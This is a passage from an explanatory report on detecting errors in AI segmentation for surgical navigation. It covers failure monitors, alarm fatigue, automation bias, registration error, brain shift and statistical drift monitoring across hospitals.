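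Paul and colleagues found a similar problem within individual masks. On breast ultrasound, they set a single threshold to miss no more than 20% of wrong pixels on average, and it missed 17.9%. Most of those pixels lay along the edge of the mask. Away from the edge, where errors include missed lesions and false detections, the monitor missed 36.4% of wrong pixels. Separate thresholds for the two areas reduced this to 20.9% but increased the flagged share of the image from 15.1% to 20.0%. That is a much better trade-off than TCSR-Monitor's, although the monitor flagged more than a third of the area in a tenth of the images.

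### How many alarms are true

As with the detectors for altered scans, most of a monitor's alarms can be false when few masks are wrong. Suppose a network produces 1,000 masks, of which 20 are wrong. A monitor catches 18 of the 20 and falsely flags 8% of the other 980:

False alarms = 980 × 0.08 ≈ 78

Share of alarms that are true = 18 / (18 + 78) ≈ 19%

About four in five alarms would be false. A false-alarm rate of 58.7%, as at the mildest severity above, would produce about 575 false alarms, and 3% of all alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

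A larger share of alarms are true if the network makes more mistakes. *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* describes a test of ScanNav, which colours the anatomy on live ultrasound during nerve blocks. Experts judged 6.5% of its identifications to be wrong, counting both missed structures and false ones. At that error rate, about 44% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be true. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) reports that a real quality-control network for fetal brain scans caught 74% of failures, and that 55% of its alarms were correct.

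With live images at 25 frames a second, an 8% false-alarm rate means two false alarms every second. Software could warn the surgeon only when most frames in the past second have been flagged. This would remove brief false alarms but slightly delay warnings, and it would not remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as smoke. Pham and colleagues say their own alarm rates are too high for clinical use unless frames are grouped in a similar way.

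### Alarm fatigue

Operating rooms already have many alarms. Schmid, Göpfert and colleagues (2011), in *The wolf is crying in the operating room*, recorded the alarms from patient monitors and anaesthesia machines during heart surgery. The alarms averaged 1.2 a minute, and 80% of them had no consequence for treatment, according to OpenAnesthesia's *clinical alarms and alarm fatigue*. At that rate, a five-hour operation would have 360 alarms.

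People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) warns that staff may come to distrust later alarms from the same device or similar ones, particularly when they are busy. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes caregivers silencing or disabling alarms, and cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established exactly how the number of alarms affects people's responses and do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue.

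If only 19% of a monitor's alarms were true, it would be about as unhelpful as the equipment in the heart surgery study. A visual warning beside the doubtful mask would probably be less disruptive than another audible alarm.

### Reliance on wrong AI output

Without a warning, doctors often accept what the software shows them. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the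 effect may be larger or smaller with a real device.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine radiologists each read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, with and without a commercial AI product. The AI put at least one false aneurysm mark on ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers were certain that the artery in question had no aneurysm in 63% of readings without the marks, but in only 23% with them. They also recommended more follow-up MRI scans with the marks, 21 instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were equally certain either way.

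The AI also helped the least experienced readers, who found every real aneurysm with it but only 69% without it. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little and showed little concern about what it might overlook.

Studies of surgeons have mostly looked at the benefits of AI assistance. In *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, an AI display on video of gallbladder surgery changed participants' judgement in 27% of cases, and 70% of those changes were towards a safer choice. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose fewer unsafe incision lines with AI assistance. Neither result shows how surgeons respond when the AI marks the wrong place. For ultrasound, no comparable experiment has given operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions during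 live scanning, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

Surgeons could also rely too heavily on the monitor and assume that a mask is right because it wasn't flagged. In the example above, only 2 of the 904 unflagged masks would be wrong, or 0.2%. But on mildly degraded video with a single threshold, TCSR-Monitor missed half of the failures and flagged 12.8% of correct masks. At those rates, about 1.2% of the unflagged masks in the example would be wrong, which is not much better than the 2% error rate without a monitor.

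## Checking detections against other guidance data

A surgical team can check an AI outline against evidence that a failure monitor lacks, including a tracked probe, fresh scans, nerve monitoring and what the team can see of the anatomy. If any of these conflicts with the outline, something is wrong or out of date. Agreement is harder to interpret because a single fault can cause the same error in two sources.

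### What each check can reveal

None of these checks can reveal every kind of error:

| Check | Missed structure | Wrong edge | Wrong label | Misplaced overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a known landmark with a tracked probe | No | Only at the point touched | No | Yes, near the landmark |
| Comparing a fresh ultrasound or CBCT with the earlier scan | Yes, if the new image shows it | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
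| Comparing optical with magnetic tracking | No | No | No | Yes, if the tracking is at fault |
| Nerve monitoring | Yes, for nerves that control muscles | Roughly | Sometimes | Yes, near the nerve |
| Counting vertebrae | Yes, if the software skipped one | No | Yes | No |
| Known anatomical limits | Yes, for organs every patient has | Only large errors | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Touching a landmark is the simplest check. FDA issued *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) after navigation errors had led to deaths and serious injuries. It advises surgeons to place the instrument's tip on an identifiable landmark, compare its real position with the one on the screen, and repeat this throughout the operation. If the tip is resting on bone but the screen shows it 4 mm above, the tracking or registration is wrong. FDA's *The Use of Non-Medtronic Devices with Medtronic’s NavLock Tracker*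 gives the same advice and warns against attaching instruments that FDA has not cleared for that tracker. The system calculates the tip's position from the instrument's expected shape, so an instrument of a different length could make the calculated position wrong.

A landmark check can pass while another part of the display is wrong. In April 2023, Medtronic (2023) warned surgeons about a software fault that displayed the wrong distance to the target, although all the navigated views remained accurate. It told them to ignore the displayed distance and to keep touching several bony landmarks, but that check would not have revealed this fault. The FDA's recall record lists tissue injury as a possible result.

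Optical and magnetic tracking fail for different reasons. Cameras lose a marker when someone stands in the way, while metal can distort a magnetic field. A gap between their readings is therefore good evidence of a tracking fault. But if both use the same incorrect registration, both will show the same wrong position. Running both also requires extra equipment. *Navigated Intraoperative Ultrasound in Functionally Eloquent Tumour Resection* (Fayez, Abougamil and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of 104 brain operations at King's College Hospital in London. Surgeons used conventional navigation in 94 of them, with optical tracking in 82 and magnetic tracking in the other 12.

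In nerve monitoring, the team applies a small electric current to the tissue and records whether a muscle responds. A response means a nerve or nerve tract controlling that muscle is close, whatever the screen shows. The absence of a response is weaker evidence, because muscle-relaxing drugs or a loose electrode can also cause it. Nerve monitoring also doesn't locate blood vessels. Erin Ralph's operation included it, but the injury she alleges was to an artery.

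The surgeon checks a vertebra's label by counting from the sacrum or a rib on an X-ray or CBCT. This check is less useful if the surgeon and the software both count from the lower end of a scan that has lost its last slices. Some people have an extra lumbar vertebra, which can mislead both the surgeon and the software. Counting from each end of the spine would catch many of these errors.

Software can check any mask against anatomical limits. An upper limit on kidney volume would probably have caught the 416 ml "kidney" in the IMPACT-Seg test, but a limit on pancreas volume might not have caught the 26 ml mask, because organ size varies among healthy people. Surgeons apply such limits too. If the screen shows the instrument tip inside solid bone while it is moving freely, the displayed position is wrong. These checks work less well in patients with unusual anatomy or missing organs.

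### Error at the target

A landmark check measures the error at the landmark, but the surgeon needs to know the error at the target. Let p be the target's position in the scan, q its real position in the patient, and T the transformation that registration calculated. The target registration error (TRE) is the distance between q and the place where the system puts the target:

TRE(p) = ‖T(p) − q‖

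The team usually can't measure this, because it would need to know q already. It can estimate the typical error from the accuracy and layout of the markers. MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a university course page, gives the usual formula:

TRE²(p) ≈ (FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

- TRE²(p) is the average squared error at the target.
- FLE, the fiducial localisation error, is the RMS distance between a marker's measured and true positions.
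- N is the number of markers.
- d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the target's distances from the three principal axes of the marker group, which are perpendicular lines through its centre that follow its shape.
- f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the markers' RMS distances from the same axes.

Suppose four markers sit at the corners of a rectangle on the forehead, 80 mm wide and 60 mm high, and the FLE is 2 mm. The markers are 30 mm from the horizontal axis, 40 mm from the vertical axis and 50 mm from the axis that runs straight back into the head. A target 100 mm behind the centre of the rectangle is 100 mm from the horizontal and vertical axes and lies on the third:

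TRE² ≈ (2² / 4) × [1 + ⅓ (100²/30² + 100²/40² + 0²/50²)] ≈ 6.8

TRE ≈ 2.6 mm

At the centre of the rectangle, the typical error would be 1.0 mm. The error grows with depth because a slight tilt in the registration moves distant points further than near ones. Placing the markers twice as far apart in both directions would reduce the error at the deep target to about 1.6 mm.

The formula assumes that marker errors are random and equally large for every marker and in every direction. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2010), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, derived a version in which the size of these random errors can vary by marker and direction. This is useful for skin markers, some of which move more than others.

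### Why a small residual proves little

After registration, many systems display how closely the markers fit. This residual, the fiducial registration error (FRE), is the RMS distance between the markers' measured positions and the positions where the registration puts them. Its average size depends on the FLE and the number of markers:

FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE²

In the forehead example, the residual would typically be 1.4 mm whether the target was between the markers (with an error of 1.0 mm) or deep in the head (2.6 mm). Using eight markers in a similar layout would reduce the deep error to about 1.8 mm but raise the typical residual to 1.7 mm. A surgeon who judged the registration by its residual would therefore prefer the one with fewer markers, even though it is less accurate for deep targets. The review *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* warns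 that the residual can mislead surgeons because it does not account for the distance from the markers to the target.

Even for the same patient and markers, an unusually small residual is not evidence that the error at the target is small. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved that for a given system with normally distributed marker errors, the residual gives no information about the error at the target. Registration shifts and rotates the scan to fit the markers as closely as possible. The fit absorbs marker errors that resemble a shift or rotation of the whole group, which moves the target, and the remaining errors form the residual. If a patient's scalp slides 3 mm and carries all the markers with it, the markers can still fit perfectly, but the target will be 3 mm off. Fitzpatrick advises surgeons to stop using the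 residual to judge accuracy.

A large residual can still be a useful warning. If a header gave a slice spacing of 1.25 mm instead of 1.0 mm, as in the earlier example, the forehead rectangle would be 75 mm high in the scan instead of 60 mm, and the best fit would leave every marker 7.5 mm out of place. *Discrepancies between frame‐ and CBCT‐based stereotactic space definition* reports that in radiosurgery, which treats brain lesions with focused radiation, larger marker errors went with larger discrepancies between the head frame and a CBCT. The clinic therefore takes an extra CBCT when the mean marker error exceeds 0.4 mm or the maximum exceeds 1.0 mm. This is consistent with Fitzpatrick's proof, which assumes a fixed level of marker error, because patient movement or an air bubble in a marker tube can raise that level.

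A better test is to leave some markers out of the registration and measure the error at those markers. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* does this for a spinal navigation system, using five markers to register the scan and three other points to measure the error. In *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, a study of 11 brain surgery patients, Mongen and Willems (2019) placed an extra marker on the scalp where they expected the surgeon to enter. This tests the registration at the entry point, but not at a tumour several centimetres below it.

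### Brain shift

All of these calculations treat the head as rigid, but the brain moves inside the skull. When the surgeon opens the dura, the membrane around the brain, fluid drains out and the brain sags. Removing tumour then leaves a cavity that the surrounding tissue partly fills. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (Cepeda, Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this brain shift can reach 20 to 25 mm at the surface and several millimetres deeper down. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma*, a review, gives average shifts of 4.6 mm at the surface after the dura is open and 5.1 mm at the deep edge of the tumour. In one series it describes, the deep edge moved more than 3 mm in 66% of cases.

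Brain shift can make a correct detection look wrong. If the deep edge of a tumour has moved 5 mm since the MRI taken before surgery, and an AI outlines it accurately on live ultrasound, the navigation system will draw that outline 5 mm from the edge shown on the MRI. Software that treated the MRI as the reference would flag the new outline, even though the MRI is out of date.

*Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman with a tumour next to the part of the brain that controls movement. After the surgeon had removed the tumour, the MRI taken before surgery showed the corticospinal tract, which carries signals to the muscles, running through the middle of the cavity. If that had been its true position, the surgeon would have cut through it. The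 team used software to realign the MRI with a new ultrasound, which moved the tract's displayed position to the edge of the cavity. Electrical stimulation there produced muscle responses, and an MRI after surgery showed the tract intact in the same place.

This is a single case that Rai and colleagues chose to demonstrate the method. Their software moves the whole MRI without stretching it, and they warn that this may not be enough at the end of an operation, when different parts of the brain have moved by different amounts.

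More flexible methods have not solved the problem. Cepeda's group tested one on 14 patients after tumour removal, using 215 landmarks that two experts had marked on both MRI and ultrasound. It reduced the average error only from 6.27 to 5.86 mm, and a conventional method reached 5.85 mm. Experts typically differ by about 1.9 mm when marking such points, which explains only part of the remaining error. Other studies have reported errors of 2 to 5 mm, but Cepeda's group deliberately included difficult points around the cavity, which are the ones surgeons most need to locate when looking for leftover tumour.

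Abdominal organs cause similar problems. In the pancreatic radiotherapy test, Hémon and colleagues also copied experts' outlines from each patient's earlier CT onto the CBCT without stretching them. For the stomach and bowel combined, the copied outlines had a Dice score of 0.690, compared with 0.735 for IMPACT-Seg's outlines on the CBCT. The patients had held their breath for both scans, which should have helped the copied outlines match. Even an imperfect AI outline on a new scan can therefore be a better guide than an expert's outline copied from an earlier one.

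### Cross-checks during operations

Fayez's team at King's College Hospital combined these checks in a series of 104 operations on tumours close to important nerve tracts or in areas that control functions such as movement and language. They checked the navigation against landmarks before opening the dura, used ultrasound repeatedly afterwards, and monitored nerves in 98 of the operations.

The team used function, rather than the visible edge of the tumour, to decide where to stop. Among patients with a documented result, surgeons left no visible tumour in 73.7% of those with metastases but in only 22.5% of those with grade 4 gliomas, the most aggressive type. Even so, of the 49 patients who had no movement problem before surgery and had a recorded outcome, 10 had one afterwards. The database does not show how many of these were permanent.

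The series had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ultrasound improved the results. Fayez and colleagues also had no record of how often ultrasound changed the surgeon's plan, which would have helped estimate how many navigation errors ultrasound caught.

In a smaller series, *General-Purpose B-Mode Intraoperative Ultrasonography in Perirolandic Brain Metastasis Surgery*, surgeons scanned through the unopened dura to check that the opening in the skull was in the right place. The opening covered the tumour in all 15 patients. This is reassuring, but 15 successes would still be plausible if navigation misplaced the opening in up to about 18% of operations.

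A 2019 recall shows why checking the target itself matters. Some combinations of Medtronic equipment could misplace electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrical pulses. According to AuntMinnie's *Medtronic recalls StealthStation DBS software*, FDA had received 33 reports, 22 of malfunctions and 11 of injuries. Medtronic told hospitals to check several landmarks before navigating. FDA said hospitals should then merge the images and compare the actual position of the electrode or its guide tube with the plan. This comparison measures the error at the target, but only once the instrument is in the brain.

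None of these studies measured how often a cross-check catches a wrong AI outline.

### Setting a disagreement limit

Two measurements of the same point rarely match exactly, so someone has to decide how large a gap should count as a fault. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the typical (RMS) error is 1.5 mm for registration, 0.5 mm for tracking and 2.0 mm for the edge of a structure on fresh ultrasound:

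√(1.5² + 0.5² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.5 mm

A gap of 2 mm is smaller than this, so it is only weak evidence of a fault. The table shows how three possible limits would perform if the errors were normally distributed and equally large in every direction:

| Limit | Alarms with no fault | Alarms with a 3 mm fault | Alarms with a 6 mm fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mm | 60% | 91% | over 99% |
| 4.1 mm | 5% | 38% | 94% |
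| 5.0 mm | 1% | 16% | 83% |

A limit of 2 mm would cause too many false alarms. A limit of 4.1 mm seems more sensible, but it would miss most 3 mm faults. The only way to catch small faults without many false alarms is to measure more accurately. The ultrasound edge would be the best place to start, because it contributes more than half of the combined squared error.

The limit should be higher than the manufacturer's average error, because individual errors often exceed the average. For Navient, an ear, nose and throat navigation system, the FDA summary on Innolitics gives a mean error of 1.52 mm in bench tests but a 99% bound of 3.68 mm. A hospital could set its own limit by recording the gaps in operations where later checks found no fault, then choosing a value that 95% of those gaps fell below.

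Brain surgery needs separate alarm limits for before and after the surgeon opens the dura. Once the dura is open, a 5 mm shift at the deep edge of a tumour would often set off an alarm set at 4.1 mm. The images would indeed disagree, but the new detection could still be correct.

A reasonable limit may also be too large for a particular operation. If an artery lies 3 mm from the planned path, a gap of less than 4.1 mm doesn't show that the path is safe. The surgeon would need a more accurate measurement or a direct view of the artery.

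### Shared causes of failure

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, both will miss the same error in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. Now suppose a shared cause defeats both checks in 5% of cases, and each independently misses 10% of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 6%

If the original 10% already includes errors from the shared cause, the two checks together miss 5.3% of errors, which is hardly better. Improving each check separately barely helps. Even if each missed only 1% of the remaining errors, together they would still miss 5% of all errors.

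Engineers can look for a shared weakness by running both checks on the same set of known faults. If each check misses 100 faults out of 1,000, about 10 should be missed by both by chance. If both miss the same 50, they probably share a weakness.

Fitzpatrick points out in a later review that head frames, markers and surface matching all align points in the image with points in the operating room, so their errors follow similar patterns. If the MRI itself is distorted, registering it again by another method may not reveal the distortion.

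Cepeda's software raises a similar issue because it produces a synthetic MRI of the whole brain, using a neural network to generate the operated area from ultrasound. The result may be easier for a surgeon to read than ultrasound, and it can show the cavity, which a stretched copy of the old MRI cannot. But the surgeon shouldn't use it to check the ultrasound, because blood that looks like tumour on the ultrasound may also appear as tumour on the synthetic MRI.

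Hémon's group measured how consistently a network segments two scans of the same patient. They ran IMPACT-Seg separately on a CT and a CBCT, aligned the two segmentations and calculated the Dice score between them. On 139 real pairs, the three-dimensional network scored 0.881, higher than its Dice score of 0.842 against the reference labels on the CBCTs.

The simulated pairs are a cleaner test because they need no alignment. Agreement on these pairs was 0.926, but the network's Dice score against the reference was only 0.877 on the CTs and 0.855 on the CBCTs. The two predictions were more like each other than like the reference, so they must have differed from it in many of the same places. Some of those differences could be mistakes in the reference, but the rest are errors that comparing the two scans would not reveal. For example, if the network shifted the vertebral labels by one level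 on both scans, the labels would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Hémon and colleagues describe agreement as a measure of consistency rather than correctness.

The same comparison would have been better at flagging TotalSegmentator's errors. On the simulated pairs, TotalSegmentator's Dice score was 0.919 on CT but 0.741 on CBCT, and the agreement between its two results was only 0.776. The results often differed because it failed mainly on CBCT. Training IMPACT-Seg on both types of scan probably made its remaining errors harder to catch with this comparison.

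Low agreement between CT and MRI outlines doesn't show which one is wrong. TotalSegmentator's MRI model was about as accurate as IMPACT-Seg on MRI, with a Dice score of 0.820 compared with 0.822. But on 52 pairs of CT and MRI scans, agreement between its outlines was 0.673, compared with 0.790 for IMPACT-Seg. Its CT outlines were probably the weaker ones, so a surgeon who rejected the MRI outline could have discarded the better one.

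### When sources conflict

If a check disagrees with the screen, the surgeon should first stop advancing the instrument, then touch several rigid landmarks with it, preferably on different sides of the target. If the screen shows the tip in the wrong place, the team should check the marker and repeat the registration, and should not trust any overlay until then. The FDA advised in 2017 against relying on the system if it still seems inaccurate after troubleshooting.

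If the landmarks match but a new ultrasound differs from the old scan, the tissue has probably moved. Scanning again from another angle helps rule out a shadow or poor contact. If the new images match each other and show the structure clearly, the surgeon should generally follow them. If the plain scans match and only the AI's mask differs, the team can hide the mask and work from the scans.

Three displays that use the same registration amount to one piece of evidence about position, so the surgeon shouldn't simply go with the majority. Nerve monitoring deserves more weight when it detects a nerve than when it doesn't. An unexpected muscle response is a good reason to stop even if every image looks clear, but the absence of a response is not a reason to cut where a reliable image shows a nerve.

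When a conflict remains unresolved, the surgeon can take a new scan if the hospital has a scanner in the operating room, continue with familiar techniques that don't need navigation, or leave some tissue in place. The team should also save the scans, the masks and the size of the discrepancy. One 3 mm gap may be chance, but the same gap in the same direction in ten patients would point to a fault in the equipment or software.

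## Monitoring drift over many operations and updating the model

A steady rise in wrong masks suggests that something has changed in the images, the patients or the software, while a single wrong mask may be an ordinary error. Hospitals and manufacturers can look for such a rise by comparing recent operations with earlier ones. This is slow, because serious errors are rare and many hospitals do only a few navigated operations a week. A hospital that does ten a week could need nine months to confirm that its error rate had doubled.

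### What hospitals can track

| Record | Possible sign of drift | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File headers | A new scanner, software version or slice spacing | At once | Some changes leave no trace in the header |
| Image features | More noise, blur or metal streaks | At once | The change may be harmless |
| Model outputs | Smaller masks, lower confidence, more alarms from a failure monitor | At once | The patients may have changed instead |
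| Surgeons' corrections | More edited, hidden or rejected masks | During or soon after surgery | Surgeons correct only the errors they notice |
| Confirmed errors | More masks that experts judge to be wrong | Days or months later | Each case takes an expert's time |

Changes in the headers are the easiest to detect and often explain the other changes. If the masks shrink in the same week that the scanner's software version changes, an engineer can start by investigating the update. Confirmed errors are the only direct measure of performance in the table, but finding them requires someone to recheck the anatomy after the operation.

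Engineers should compare images from the same stage of the same type of operation. Otherwise, if surgeons started taking an extra ultrasound scan after removing each tumour, the monthly averages would change even though the software worked as before.

Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately whether the data have changed and whether the model has become worse by more than an agreed amount. If M₀ is the model's score before release and M₁ is its score now, the second test looks for evidence that:

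M₀ − M₁ > τ

Choosing τ is a clinical judgement. If τ is 0.03, a fall in the average Dice score from 0.85 to 0.83 doesn't count as a failure, however many scans confirm it. Without such a limit, a manufacturer with data from thousands of operations would get alarms about differences too small to matter. Most manufacturers may not be running either test. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

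### Comparing recent scans with a reference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two sets of numbers are likely to come from the same distribution. For every value x, it compares the share of reference scans at or below x with the share of new scans at or below x, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose the software records its average confidence inside the mask for each of 500 reference scans and 50 new ones. Average confidence was below 0.95 in 30% of the reference scans and 55% of the new scans. If no other confidence value gives a larger gap, D is 0.25. With samples of these sizes, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.20 only 5% of the time, so the outputs have probably changed. With ten new scans, that threshold would be about 0.43, and a gap of 0.25 would be weak evidence of a change.

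The test doesn't show why the outputs changed or whether the masks are worse. A hospital that ran it weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate could also expect two or three false alarms a year.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to a small problem that persists. It adds up the deviations from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is this week's measurement, m is its expected value and k is the deviation the hospital will tolerate. The sum S never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't offset a later problem. An alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen limit.

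Suppose a hospital does ten operations a week and its surgeons normally correct the mask in one of them. It sets k at 0.5 and the alarm limit at 4:

| Week | Corrections | Corrections − 1.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2 | +0.5 | 4.0 (alarm) |

None of these weeks is alarming by itself. Even at the normal rate, about 7% of weeks would have three or more corrections. If the operations are independent of each other, this rule would raise a false alarm about once every three years and would take about eight weeks on average to detect a doubling of the rate. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

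The hospital should also monitor for a fall in corrections, which could mean either that the masks have improved or that the surgeons have stopped checking them.

### The 2024 chest X-ray experiments

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, which suggests that manufacturers can't rely on tracking accuracy alone. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a network for detecting 14 abnormalities.

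The network's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic, even though many patients had a disease absent from the earlier images. A test that combined image features with the network's outputs detected the shift in the data, after a delay. It used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each of two sets with their similarity across the sets.

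The group then created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients. Detection depended heavily on the number of images. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in the share of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A hospital that does ten navigated operations a week, with one scan each, would take almost eight years to collect 4,000 scans.

The combined test's sensitivity also depended on patients' age. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it only detected an increase in patients over 65 once the increase reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a hospital can't assume a test that detects one kind of shift will detect another.

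A shift that leaves accuracy unchanged may need no response. But AUROC can miss a drop in accuracy at a fixed threshold, as the earlier example showed. In these experiments, scores for individual abnormalities also changed more than the averages did, so a manufacturer of surgical software should track each structure separately.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose 2% of a device's masks are normally wrong, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting the rise. The number of checked cases it needs is approximately:

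n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04:

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.02]² ≈ 391

At ten operations a week, this takes 39 weeks. The hospital would expect about 8 wrong masks in that time at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

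The calculation assumes that the hospital already knows its normal error rate. If it has to estimate both rates, it needs about 900 checked cases from before the change and another 900 from after it. Larger changes are much easier to detect, as are changes in a measurement that software can take from every scan:

| Change to detect | Cases needed | Weeks at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 2% to 3% | 1,398 | 140 |
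| Errors rise from 2% to 4% | 391 | 39 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 10% | About 40 | 4 |
| Average image noise rises by half a standard deviation | 25 | 2.5 |

A sensible approach is for the hospital to use image measurements as an early warning and confirmed errors to judge whether the warning matters. Checking the masks on which several models disagree first would find errors faster, as it did in the IMPACT-Seg test, but the hospital would still need to check a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

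### Pooling cases across hospitals

Twenty hospitals doing ten operations a week each would together reach 391 cases in two weeks. Pooling their cases works well if a faulty software update affects all of them. But if errors double at only one hospital, perhaps because it has bought a new scanner, the pooled rate rises from 2% to only 2.1%. Detecting that rise would take about 123,000 cases, or almost 12 years. The affected hospital would find the problem much sooner by monitoring its own cases.

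Separate monitoring also has a drawback. If each of the 20 hospitals runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a false alarm. Reducing the risk for the whole group to about 5% would raise the number of cases each hospital needs from 391 to about 780.

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared central and local monitoring in a simulation. Their model used breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate a tumour. They treated four sources of data as four hospitals, added artificial drift to the model's outputs, and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each new batch. They scored the alarms with F1, which is the Dice formula applied to true and false alarms:

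| Monitoring | Reference data | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | All sites | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.671 |
| Local | All sites | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.723 |
| Local | The same site | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| Local | The site's first batch after release | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.685 |
| Local | All sites, gradually replaced by the site's own data | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.743 |

Central monitoring missed almost half of the drift. Local monitoring that compared each site with data from all sites caught most of it but raised many false alarms, probably because the sites already differed. Comparing each site with its own earlier data gave the best balance between catching drift and avoiding false alarms.

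These results are only suggestive. The test set had 300 cases in total, and two of the sites had 11 and 14 reference cases. The standard deviations of the F1 scores between runs were 0.15 to 0.37, which is large compared with the differences between the methods. The drift consisted of random values, which may be easier or harder to detect than the effects of a real scanner change.

The gradually updated reference is attractive for a new hospital with no data of its own. Its rules block updates when the test detects drift, but a decline too slow for the test to detect could still become part of the reference. Keeping a fixed copy of the original reference would guard against this.

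Rafael-Palou and colleagues also propose measuring the share of sites that have an alarm at the same time. If 15 of 20 hospitals raise an alarm in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if only one does, it makes more sense to check that hospital's scanner or patients first.

### The FAMOS simulation

Pooling can also raise privacy problems, because hospitals may not be allowed to send patients' scans elsewhere. A federated system avoids this by analysing the scans inside each hospital and sharing only summary results. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such a system on old chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. The platform belongs to Newton's Tree, a company that employs several of the researchers. The system used two commercial AI products to process 898 X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other,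 and results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

The software looked for unusual images by reducing each X-ray to 27 numbers and measuring how far these lay from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust. The group reports that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, mostly poor positioning, implants or artefacts. However, they set the threshold to flag just under a tenth of the same collection, so the number of flagged images is not evidence of drift. They also don't report how many of the unflagged images had quality problems.

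For the AI's findings, the group used a CUSUM adjusted for each patient's age and sex. The sum rises more when the AI reports a finding that was less expected for that patient. When the CUSUM is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a positive result adds 0.60 if its expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. This adjustment keeps a month with many elderly patients from being mistaken for a fault in the AI.

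The charts signalled a change in three findings for one product and one finding for the other. Some or all of these signals may be false, because the group set each chart's false-alarm rate at about 5% and made no correction for running many charts. If the two products had 40 findings in total, each with one chart for increases and another for decreases, chance alone would produce about four signals. Nobody had added a known fault to the data, so the simulation can't show how many real faults the charts would catch.

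The group also asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust but rose at the second, from about 70% to 83% by the statistical model's estimate. Readers there may have been relying on the AI too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. Luis and colleagues could not tell which without correct diagnoses for the X-rays. A fall in surgeons' corrections could have the same two explanations, so a hospital that saw one should have an expert check some of the masks that surgeons accepted.

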